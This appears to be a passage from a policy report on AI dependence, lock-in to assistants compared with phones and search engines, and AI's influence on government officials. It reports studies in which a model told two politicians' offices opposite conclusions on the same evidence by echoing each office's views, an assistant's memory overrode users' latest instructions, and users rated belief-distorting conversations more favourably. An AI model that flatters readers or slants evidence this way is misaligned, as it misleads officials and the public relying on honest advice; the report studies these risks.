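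Many young adults also seem to notice their own dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter agreed that they felt dependent. Participants associated dependence with constant use, delegating tasks and wanting to save effort, and they described a gradual loss of abilities and confidence. Those who called themselves dependent did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction. A government that used such a questionnaire might therefore miss dependence among its staff. The survey recorded how people felt about their abilities but did not test those abilities.

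### Handing over personal decisions

Most of this research concerns tasks with a right answer. National autonomy also depends on people forming their own views of what is true and what matters, and the evidence on that comes mainly from private life.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral judgements, and that the user was handing over actions that ought to express their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude over 50 or more exchanges for the exact words of romantic messages, and apparently sent them as written. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and said things such as "it wasn't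 me".

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user's beliefs had been distorted, and in 0.018%, signs that the user had acted against their own values. They consider these figures a lower bound, because people who regret following an assistant's advice may never go back and say so.

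These are shares of conversations, so it is hard to say how many people are affected. The severe cases probably cluster among a small number of people in distress, so most users would never have one and a few would have them often. If the cases were spread evenly, someone who has five conversations a day, or about 1,800 a year, would have the most common kind once or twice a year.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, the category closest to politics. In software development, which accounted for some 40% of all use, the share was below 1%. Among conversations on which users had sent feedback, the share appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated conversations with such cases more favourably than average, which is a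 problem for any company that trains its models on user approval.

Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and they had another Claude model classify the conversations, though its classifications were usually close to those of human raters. They looked at one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether anybody's judgement weakened over months. They count losing a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Their example of a loss that does not count is someone who gives up navigating by the stars and uses GPS. That is fair for an individual driver, but the US Naval Academy's decision to bring back celestial navigation suggests that a state may need to keep skills its citizens can safely drop.

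Talking to an AI every day for a month may change whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a human about such things fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The shift was smaller among people who could talk about anything, and there was hardly any among those who kept to impersonal topics.

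The last result is reassuring about office work, since an official who uses an assistant for spreadsheets is in much the same position, but less so about assistants that people use for everything. The participants only reported what they would prefer, and nobody checked whether they later confided less in their friends or whether the change outlasted the study. Still, this evidence comes closer than the skill experiments to the change in values that Buijsman and colleagues thought would be hardest to reverse.

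### Why years of use are hard to study

None of these studies followed working adults for years alongside a similar group who went without AI, so there is still no measured rate to compare with the 5% annual decline in the earlier illustration. The actual rate could be close to zero for an experienced doctor and much higher for a programmer who has stopped reading code.

The short experiments cannot show how much ability people lose through long-term use of AI. Liu and colleagues measured a loss of six percentage points after a session with an assistant. Such losses plainly don't keep adding up with every session, because anyone who started at 77% would then be unable to solve a single fraction problem after 13 sessions. The loss might vanish overnight and return with the next session, in which case it would hardly matter to a country. Or it might build up for some months and then level off,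 as the decline in monthly exam scores in the Chinese schools seems to have done. Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after the assistant was removed, so their results fit either pattern.

A proper test would need people willing to do without AI for years, and they are becoming scarce. By mid-2025 only about a fifth of the Chinese students had never used it, and students who avoid it for that long are probably unusual in other ways. METR's developers resisted doing even half their tasks without AI. The tools also keep changing, so a five-year study that began today would measure the effect of assistants that nobody still used when it ended.

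Researchers usually look for deskilling by comparing what the same people can do before and after they start using AI. Even a good study of this kind on today's officials could miss the larger loss, which is among new officials who never learn to do the work without AI. If a recruit joins a ministry in 2027 and never writes a forecast without an assistant, researchers would have no earlier performance to compare hers with, so they would see no decline.

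## Do people stay with one assistant out of habit, as with smartphones and search engines?

People seem to be less attached to one AI assistant than they are to a phone or a search engine. Most users have a favourite, but many also use a second assistant for some tasks, and switching between chatbots is easy. The evidence for this comes mainly from surveys, because nobody seems to have run experiments on assistants like those economists have run on search engines. The best search experiment separates several reasons for staying that all look like habit.

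### Paying Google users to try Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Competition authorities blame this partly on contracts that make Google the default search engine, while Google says its product is better and users can easily switch to a rival. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on 1,461 American desktop users, 96% of whom mostly used Google. For two months, a browser extension recorded which search engine each person used.

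The economists randomly assigned most of the Google users to one of three groups. The figures for Bing's share include people who turned the money down.

| What the economists did | Bing's share of the group's searches a month or more later |
|---|---|
| Made people choose a search engine and helped them change the setting | 2.5% |
| Offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made people choose | 22% |
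| Offered $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then left people alone | 40% |

Requiring people to choose a search engine made them consider switching and removed the effort of doing so, but it raised Bing's share by only 1.2 percentage points (1.1 in the 2025 version of the paper). Most Google users therefore stayed because they believed Google was better.

Many people had underestimated how good Bing was. Those who had used it for two weeks were far more likely to choose it when given the same choice and the same help. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% kept using it. When the economists asked why they had stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected.

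Inattention can keep people using a search engine they were paid to try. After people accepted money to make Bing their default for two days, nobody asked them to choose again. Bing still had 60% of their searches after two weeks and 46% after two months. Some had come to prefer it, but in an exit survey, 42% of those who stayed with Bing said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. The economists estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to the choice at all.

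Habit in the narrower sense is harder to isolate, because someone who has merely grown used to Bing behaves the same way as someone who has learned that it is good. The economists model both as a rise in Bing's perceived quality. Among people who deliberately stayed with Bing, 57% said they had got accustomed to it. Even so, a third of the people who tried Bing gave up Google after only two weeks, so their old habit cannot have been very strong.

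The switching cost S in the earlier condition for staying, V(A) + S ≥ V(B), is close to zero between Google and Bing. The economists' estimate works out at less than a cent per fortnight. People stayed with Google because they underestimated Bing's value, V(B), or never compared the two. The median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 afterwards. Many people were nearly indifferent to begin with, so this fall of 21 cents changed their choice. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31%, but Google still kept 26% when the offer was $25.

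For some participants, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page. These participants rated Bing lower than the others did, but the economists found no clear effect on how many kept using it. The experiment was too small to rule out a fall of up to nine percentage points in Bing's share. Still, the result is consistent with the worry that a supplier could let its product get worse for some time before users leave.

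Defaults can therefore be powerful even when switching is very easy. In the economists' model, a choice screen on Chrome would raise Bing's market share by 1.3 percentage points, while making Bing the default in every browser would raise it by 39. But the new default would leave users worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year each, because many people who strongly prefer Google would never get round to switching back. A government that gives every official the same assistant similarly sets a default. Some officials will keep using it only because it is the default, although people probably notice a bad draft sooner than slightly worse search results.

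These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because changing a default may be harder on a phone than on a desktop computer, and people who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to switch for money. Three of the five economists have worked at Microsoft Research, whose parent company owns Bing, and a fourth has done litigation consulting for Google.

### What keeps people with one kind of phone

Changing phones is more trouble than changing a browser setting. An iPhone owner who moves to Android has to find replacements for apps, perhaps pay for some again, and transfer photos and messages. Friends may use a messaging service that works less well between the two systems. An Apple watch or laptop may lose some features, and the owner has to learn new menus and gestures.

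In *Estimating Consumer Inertia in Repeated Choices of Smartphones*, Grzybowski and Nicolle (2021) estimated in money how much trouble it is to switch phones. They tracked the handset choices of 9,799 customers of one European mobile operator from 2011 to 2014. Of the iPhone owners who changed handsets, 66% moved to another iPhone, while 11% of people with basic phones moved to one. Part of that gap exists because iPhone owners like iPhones, so their model allows tastes to differ between customers.

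By one estimate, switching to a different operating system put off the average smartphone customer as much as a €520 price rise would have. Switching brands put them off as much as a rise of about €255. The handsets cost only about €319 on average.

The €520 is a rough estimate. Grzybowski and Nicolle obtained it by dividing by a price effect that they report to one significant digit, and rounding alone would allow anything from about €415 to €690. Their estimates also fell when they included people's first choice of smartphone in the model. The data are also old, and people can now move their photos and contacts more easily.

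The study found that leaving the iPhone was harder than leaving Android, perhaps because many iPhone owners also had an iPad or a Mac. People who had already changed operating systems found it easier to change again, which suggests that part of the difficulty is learning how to switch. If the same is true of AI, a ministry that changes assistants every few years will find each change easier than a ministry that has never switched.

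Few people switch between iPhone and Android. According to figures published by the UK government, 8% of iPhone buyers had come from Android, and 5% of Android buyers had come from an iPhone. In July 2026 TechSpot reported a survey that put loyalty among American iPhone owners at 87%. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), has given Apple's and Google's mobile platforms "strategic market status", a legal finding that a company has substantial and entrenched market power. TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Confirms Apple and Google Hold ‘Strategic Market Status’* lists limited switching among the regulator's concerns.

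Satisfied customers also stay, so low switching does not prove that people are stuck. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, doubts that learning a new system is much of a barrier for people who already move between several at work, at school and at home. Grzybowski and Nicolle's model estimates that without switching costs, the iPhone's share in their sample would have fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. On that estimate, switching costs accounted for about a fifth of that share, and most of the rest came from people who wanted an iPhone.

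### Skill, temptation and the strength of habit

Murray and Häubl (2007), in *Explaining Cognitive Lock-In*, argued that people become locked in to a product partly because they learn to operate it without thinking. A rival that works differently then feels worse, even if it would be just as good with practice. In three experiments, they found that the effect depended on how much experience people had, how many errors they made while learning, and what they were trying to do when they chose.

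Labrecque, Wood and colleagues (2016) distinguish this sort of lock-in, where a person weighs up the effort of learning something new, from slipping automatically back into an old routine. For example, an official might decide that a new assistant is not worth learning, or she might decide to adopt it but still open the old one out of habit.

Learned skill should tie people to AI assistants less than to phones. Nearly all assistants accept ordinary typed language, so most of what a user learns about asking good questions also works with other assistants. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* tells people leaving ChatGPT that they have little to relearn. By contrast, a QWERTY typist's skill was of little use on a different keyboard.

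Forcing people to use one product may make them want to leave it. Murray and Häubl (2011), in *Freedom of Choice, Ease of Use, and the Formation of Interface Preferences*, ran an experiment in which participants chose between interfaces and the choice had real consequences. A market leader gains an advantage when people have learned its interface, but people also react against feeling that they have no choice. The experiment strongly supported the view that this reaction cancels the advantage. This could be one reason so many officials in Japan and France use assistants other than the official one, though a simpler reason is that they think the others are better.

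Habit can also make people use a technology more than they want to, which is different from preferring one brand of it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with around 2,000 American adults, some of whom earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of social media and a few other phone apps. During the three weeks of payments, they cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Roughly a fifth of the reduction had lasted, so the habit was real but not very strong.

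Other participants received a tool for setting their own daily time limits. They had no incentive to use it, yet 89% did, and the group's average use fell by 16%. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People probably wouldn't pay to restrict themselves unless they expected to give in to temptation. From both results, the economists estimate that use would be 31% lower if people had no problems with self-control.

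The effect varied widely between participants, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital Addiction* (2021), the same economists' original paper on the experiment, also found signs that people pay little attention to how today's use raises tomorrow's. If that carries over to AI, officials may not foresee how dependent they will become, even if each decision to use an assistant is sensible.

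Evidence from social media, however, applies poorly to office software. People use an assistant at work mainly to finish a task, and few will wish they had used it less. The evidence fits companion chatbots and general-purpose assistants on personal phones better. It also concerns how much people use a whole class of products, so it supports the worry that people will struggle to do without AI more than the worry that they will be stuck with one assistant.

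### How long Huawei took to replace Android

Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, had to leave a foreign operating system whether or not its customers wanted to. In May 2019 the American government put it on a trade blacklist that cut it off from Google's Android services. Huawei launched its own system, HarmonyOS, that August. Fortune (2024) reports that Huawei built the early versions on Android, so customers could keep using the apps they knew.

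Huawei's complete break from Android took more than five years. Caixin Global (2025) dates it to October 2024, when Huawei released the first version of HarmonyOS that could run without any part of Android. According to Yicai Global's *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million*, Huawei had put more than 10,000 researchers on the project, and developers had to rebuild every app from scratch.

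Adapting apps was probably the largest expense for everyone else. The co-founder of a company that publishes foreign software in China told AFP that one agency had quoted 2 million yuan, or $275,500, to adapt a single foreign app, according to another Fortune (2024) report. HarmonyOS had more than 30,000 apps by June 2025. Adapting them all at that price would have cost about $8 billion, but most surely cost much less, because Chinese developers adapted their own apps and many apps are simple.

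ABI Research's *HarmonyOS* describes a plan by the city government of Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, for local companies to produce 10% of all HarmonyOS apps in China by the end of 2024. Even with this state help, the new system did not pass what Huawei calls its "survival line", the smallest number of devices that would keep developers interested, until around the end of 2025. It then had 27 million devices, according to Gizmochina (2025).

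The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's home-grown software advances, as HarmonyOS installed on 55 million phones* reports that the number of phones with HarmonyOS had roughly doubled in 2026. But HarmonyOS had only 4% of the world market at the end of 2024 and 16% of the Chinese market in late 2025, when Android, which began in California, still had 61%.

Customers' reluctance to switch seems to have been a smaller obstacle than the engineering. Prompted by Huawei's case, Grzybowski and Nicolle simulated what would happen if Samsung replaced Android with its own system. In their model, Samsung's share would fall only from 34.2% to 31.7% if customers valued the new system as much as Android. But few customers will value a new system that much until developers have rebuilt the apps for it.

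Huawei also had an advantage that most countries would lack. Lawfare points out that China blocks Google, so Chinese phone makers already ran their own apps and services. A Huawei owner in Shanghai lost little when Google's services disappeared, while one in Madrid lost Google Maps, Gmail and the app store. China's success at home is therefore weak evidence that a European country could make the same move in five years.

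A country replacing a foreign chatbot would have an easier task than Huawei in one respect, because it would not have to rebuild a library of 30,000 apps and open-weight models already exist. A ministry would be in a position closer to Huawei's if it had connected AI agents to hundreds of its own databases and forms in a way that worked with only one supplier.

### How many assistants people use

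The best recent survey suggests that users of AI assistants switch between products far more than users of search engines do. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58%, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task. Zou works at Profound, a company in the AI market. She recruited participants through an online panel but weighted the results to resemble the population of AI users.

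The 43% is a fairly generous measure. Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, skipping any they didn't do, and counted anyone who named at least two different assistants. Someone who used Claude for coding and ChatGPT for everything else would count. The other 57% named the same assistant every time.

Even so, the contrast with search is large. In the Bing experiment, only 6.6% of people did more than a tenth of their searches on a search engine other than their default. The true figure is probably higher, because the economists had screened out some people who used several search engines, but it is unlikely to be close to 43%.

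People also seem to choose assistants partly for what they do well. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of users when coding, nearly as many as ChatGPT's 39%, despite its small share overall. If habit alone decided, people would code with the same assistant they used for other tasks. But Zou does not claim to have separated habit from a good fit with the task. A programmer who tried Claude first and never looked further would look the same in the survey as one who had compared all the assistants.

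Wrong beliefs about rivals may matter here, as they did with Bing. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Either trying Claude raised people's opinion of it, or people who already trusted it were more likely to try it. A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment like the one with Bing could.

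In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, 11 of the 14 who had made Claude their main assistant had come from ChatGPT, so the market leader does lose customers. The survey also found that Claude users who used more assistants were less satisfied with Claude. Some of them may have been using several assistants temporarily while they looked for a better one, rather than to divide up their work.

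Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten people in their twenties to keep a diary of their AI use for four days. All ten had a main assistant and used others to check facts, polish drafts or do specialised work. One switched as soon as a rival scored higher on benchmarks. Three had a lasting preference based on a good early impression, and four sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining themselves to another seemed too much work. A wildlife photographer said he could spend a day "taming Claude" to understand his interest in birds, but found the idea too annoying. The researchers recruited only people who already used several assistants, so the effort of explaining themselves to a new one seems to discourage even frequent switchers.

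Using a second service regularly makes it much easier to cope when the main one fails. In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline worldwide for about six hours. Valet (2026), in *User Behavior in Digital Markets*, studied minute-by-minute records from people in the United States and Spain, and found that those who already used alternatives moved to them at roughly ten times the rate of those who did not. Among the heaviest users of the three services, part of the change lasted at least four weeks, perhaps because the outage had shown them what else was available.

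Developers who lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 likewise moved to other models. Such flexibility protects well against tool lock-in but does little against the other two kinds of dependence.

### What memory and connected accounts change

An assistant that remembers its user may become harder to leave with each month of use, as Brcic argued. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that people who have confided in their assistant will find it psychologically as well as practically hard to leave. Both arguments are theoretical, and neither source measures how many people stay for this reason.

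AI companies have already made switching assistants easier in practice, at least for ordinary chatbots. In March 2026 Google announced tools that import a user's memories and full chat history from other assistants into Gemini (Google, *Make the switch*, 2026). Users download their history from the old assistant and upload the file, which can take up to a day (Google, *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*). ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms* describes a similar tool for Claude, in which users copy and paste a summary of what the old assistant had stored about them.

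Suppose a rival assistant would save an official five minutes every working day, but she would need ten hours to give it the information her current assistant already has. She would need 120 working days to recover that time, and many people would not bother to switch. If an import tool cut the ten hours to two, she would need only 24 working days.

Computing charges do not seem to prevent switching either. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same long conversation history to two companies' models. Sending it to the rival for the first time cost 44% to 47% less than sending it all to the original company again. The paper compared only one pair of models, and a company usually charges less for history that it has recently processed and kept ready. But the finding suggests that effort and habit are bigger obstacles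 than price for a business that holds its own conversation records.

Import tools work only if the old assistant's maker lets people export their history, and the market leader has the least reason to make that easy. Portability rules could require makers to allow exports, but for now users rely on the companies' goodwill. The tools also transfer only the information an assistant has stored about a person, so someone who changes personal agents still has to reconnect every account.

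An assistant's memory can also tie people to their past decisions, even if they never think of changing assistants. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied cases where an assistant relied on its picture of a user instead of the user's latest request. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it. Of these, 75% sent the letter, including 11 who still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

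Some of the others may have decided that suspending was better, so the experiment does not show that all of them were misled. But the 11 had carried out a decision that was not theirs. National autonomy includes being able to revise a choice, and an assistant with five years of a ministry's old policies in its memory might draft new ones to match without anyone noticing. Switching to a rival would not fix this if the ministry imported the same memories.

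### Where the comparison with phones breaks down

| | Smartphones | Search engines | AI assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Strong, and few buyers change system | Strong, with a good deal of inattention | Moderate, since most users have a favourite but four in five have tried another |
| Network effects | Strong, through apps and messaging | Weak between users, though more data improves results slightly | Weak between individuals, stronger in offices that share prompts and agents |
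| Stored data | Photos, messages and purchases | Little that most users would miss | Growing, with memories easier to move than connected accounts |
| Skill loss | Mostly narrow skills, such as finding the way | Mostly remembering and looking up facts | Potentially broad, including writing, analysis and judgement |
| Ease of substitution | Hard, because it takes a new handset and new apps | Very easy | Easy for a chatbot, harder for an agent with many connections |

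People are less attached to AI products than the comparison with phones suggests. A phone buyer chooses one expensive device every few years, while a chatbot user can open a rival in another browser tab and try it on the same question. People do not need their friends to use the same assistant, and what they learn from using one mostly applies to others. These differences could shrink if personal agents become common, because a user is unlikely to let two agents spend her money.

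The comparison with smartphones and search engines understates how much of a person's work an assistant can take over. Someone who switches from an iPhone to Android spends some money and an afternoon, but has usually given up few skills that matter to a government. People who switch from Google to Bing still have to read the results and decide which to believe. An official who switches assistants may leave as much of the drafting and judgement to the new one as to the old.

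## How far AI tools shape what officials decide

AI assistants already influence what officials read and write, but there is little evidence on how often they change what a government decides. Most recorded use is clerical. In experiments, wrong advice from an AI system leads people to wrong answers, though trained people working on familiar tasks seem to resist it better than the general public. Outsiders have the most difficulty seeing the uses that matter most, in which a minister or adviser uses a chatbot to work out what the problem is.

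### What officials ask assistants to do

The British Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 of its staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, from October to December 2024. It then asked them to keep a diary of every use for a week, and about a third did. The table groups the uses listed in the department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by how close they come to policy judgement.

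| Kind of use | Times recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings, emails and scheduling | 568 | 40% |
| Checking, editing and presenting work | 284 | 20% |
| Simple questions and searches | 181 | 13% |
| Drafting reports and briefings, brainstorming, summarising research, analysing data | 289 | 20% |
| Code and other uses | 102 | 7% |

About a fifth of the uses therefore involved framing options or weighing evidence. The line between these and administrative uses is blurred, because a meeting summary that leaves out the only objection changes what an absent director knows. The diaries are also two years old, and today's assistants can do much more of the analysis. But accounts from elsewhere are similar. In UNSW BusinessThink's *GenAI opportunities and risks for the Australian public service*, public servants described mostly administrative uses. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European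 Commission's research service, interviewed 31 people in eight European administrations, who described using AI to draft emails, summarise reports and sometimes flag compliance problems, often with commercial tools outside official channels.

Some work that looks clerical can affect policy a good deal. When a British ministry consults the public, somebody has to sort the replies into themes, and ministers usually see the themes rather than the replies. *Building better government*, a page from the British government's AI unit, estimates that doing this by hand takes about 75,000 working days a year and costs about £20 million. The unit's tool, Consult, now does some of the sorting. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that officials used it on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry that informed the decision to abolish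 the regulator, Ofwat.

The unit summarises its tests of Consult in *Insights*. In the water review, human reviewers left the tool's choice of themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses. In a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers left 73% unchanged and took only 19 seconds to review each response. These figures are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because reviewers may leave a suggestion unchanged when they are too tired to question it, not only when they agree with it.

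A Scottish test was better because experts also sorted more than 2,000 responses by hand. Consult made little difference to the overall ranking of themes, but this is reassuring only about common complaints. If three engineers among 50,000 respondents had spotted a flaw in the plan, losing their point would not have altered the ranking. In a consultation with 800 responses, officials still had to read every one to write the full report, which would be much harder with 50,000.

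### How much time Copilot saves

British civil servants in a larger trial estimated that Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that this equals about two weeks a year. The trial, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, covered 20,000 government employees in late 2024.

The Department for Business and Trade measured savings more strictly. The evaluators counted time as lost if people used Copilot for a task they would otherwise have skipped, or if they threw away what it produced. They found small savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work. They found no evidence that the department got more done, and colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement, although productivity was not the evaluation's main focus.

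The evaluators also watched six people work with Copilot and five work without it. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that Copilot users made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate, although the diaries had suggested that Copilot might save time on it.

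Eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but a field experiment in the public sector found a similar split. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff using generative AI scored 17% higher for quality on a documents task and finished it 34% faster. On a data task, their quality scores were 12% lower and they saved no time. The data result is probably more out of date than the rest, because newer models are much better at analysis. At the time, though, an official who used AI for both kinds of task could have produced a more persuasive briefing with weaker data analysis behind it.

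Managers may not know which parts of a document to check because they can't tell which parts an AI tool wrote. In an Australian Government trial of Copilot, 61% of managers could not confidently identify its output, according to the trial's *Evaluation findings*. A manager who knew that Copilot had written the paragraph on costs could at least ask where the figures came from.

### Redbox and what replaced it

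The British government built its own AI assistant, Redbox, and closed it within about two years. Redbox let civil servants use commercial language models securely for jobs such as drafting emails, summarising documents and brainstorming. By summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. In October, the government's AI unit announced it was winding Redbox down because departments could now get Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

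In a 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the minister Ian Murray said that "more modern, widely available platforms" had superseded several of the UK government's own AI pilots. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that the government also closed Parlex, a tool for searching parliamentary debates. It had been rolling the tool out to the prime minister's office only the previous November.

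When British officials lost Redbox, a familiar AI tool, they could move to Copilot and Gemini, which is good evidence that a government can escape lock-in to a tool. But the change did not reduce Britain's dependence on foreign suppliers. Redbox sent officials' questions to American models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, through software that the government controlled. With Copilot and Gemini, the software is American too, so the government lost some of its ability to change the model without changing the product.

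It is harder to say whether officials had come to rely on AI itself. Redbox's 6,000 users sent 30,000 messages a week, or five each, so the average user could hardly have depended on it. A few heavy users may have sent most of the messages, and many officials were probably using other assistants as well. The government has not published figures on how many Redbox users moved to Copilot, or on how well any of them worked in between. It closed Redbox because better alternatives were available, so the closure was an easier test of reliance than a forced removal such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude.

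In one department, officials came to use AI for work that involves more judgement. The Department for Business and Trade had developed its own version of Redbox, and kept it after the central unit retired the original code. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how this version became a set of specialised tools. One checks submissions, the papers in which officials ask ministers for decisions. A policy adviser praised the way it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". The department is also building a tool to help plan trade negotiations from precedents.

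A tool that challenges an official's argument may well improve her judgement, because she has to write the argument first. But she could also learn to write whatever passes the check. For example, if the tool tended to flag evidence from interviews but not evidence from statistics, officials might gradually stop including interviews.

### What ministers say and what the records show

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the answer and tries again, usually for four or five rounds.

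AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, used Germany's freedom-of-information law to request the prompts he wrote in his official capacity. His ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots as digital minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, published in April 2026, sets out both accounts and argues that his thinking clearly affects how he runs the ministry.

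Both accounts could be literally true if Wildberger uses a private account and his ministry regards that as private thinking. He may also have exaggerated, since a digital minister has a reason to look enthusiastic about AI. But if he does spend an hour or two a day this way, a chatbot helps to organise his ideas before any civil servant sees them. An official who later reviewed his proposal could not tell which options had come from Claude.

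AI tools can shape a decision at the framing stage, when the options are set out, and reviewers can easily miss this. A fact-checker can find a wrong number in a list of three options, but only someone who knows the subject well enough to think of a fourth option can notice that it is missing.

Other governments have been only slightly more open. *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, but there were only seven. Some were trivial, such as which podcasts he should appear on. He also asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and the explanation a minister accepts for that can shape policy. The British government has since rejected broader requests for prompts as "vexatious". When AlgorithmWatch published, Germany's Chancellery was overdue in answering a similar request about Friedrich Merz, who had said in a speech that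 an AI tool produced astonishing suggestions for a pensions law, "even down to specific wording".

Official registers of AI tools are of limited help because they describe a tool's formal role. In its *Redbox* record, the British technology department (DSIT) stated that Redbox had no place in any decision-making process and that users were responsible for checking its answers. That was true of the software, but an official could still ask Redbox for three options and put them to a minister that afternoon.

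Researchers could not measure a chatbot's influence on an official from his prompts alone, even if they had all of them. If Wildberger asked for three ideas and adopted the second, he might have thought of it anyway. To find out, researchers would need to know what he thought before he opened the chatbot, or to give similar officials different advice and compare their decisions.

### When the answer depends on who is reading

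AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models respond to prompts like those officials might write. Training material for officials often recommends adding context, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer. The tests showed that this context can change what a model presents as the evidence.

In one example, a policy analyst asked a model for help replying to two German politicians who were preparing for a hearing on AI regulation. The task was to assess whether the evidence better supported strong regulation or caution about it. The model's answer to the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, while its answer to the office of Merz, a conservative, described it as favouring caution. Both answers stated "medium confidence", although both politicians had asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainty.

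AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the two emails also expressed different views on regulation. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation and feared that big companies would entrench their power. Merz's office said it worried about the cost of compliance. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The model was therefore probably agreeing with the views each office had expressed, rather than responding to the name alone.

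That makes the example less surprising but arguably more worrying, because officials usually know what their minister wants. Human advisers also adjust their advice to the reader, but an adviser who told two politicians opposite things about the same evidence would risk her reputation if they compared notes.

In another test, AlgorithmWatch asked models to rate an argument for nuclear power and changed only its supposed source. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, but 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The lower score reflected doubt that the foundation would make such an argument. Many people would take an argument more seriously if it had persuaded an opponent. There was some reason to doubt the attribution, which was in fact invented, but that doubt should not have lowered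 the argument's score. An official who asked only for a score would not have known that it reflected doubt about the source.

In these small tests, AlgorithmWatch did not try to measure how often changing the prompt changes the answer, and it reports that similar prompt changes sometimes had no effect. In some cases the model noted in its output that it was being asked to support a particular presumption. The examples show that an official can get a different verdict on the evidence by describing the reader differently, but not how many real briefings this has affected or whether it happens less with newer models.

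### Whether officials catch wrong advice

Before ChatGPT was released, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands that are among the best known on automation bias in government. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

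In a second experiment, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whoever had made the prediction. The researchers called this selective adherence. In a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, they found neither selective adherence nor automation bias. They suspected that selective adherence was absent because a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, had made officials more careful.

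Later studies disagree about automation bias partly because they tested different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that matched their work. When experts doing familiar tasks did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker.

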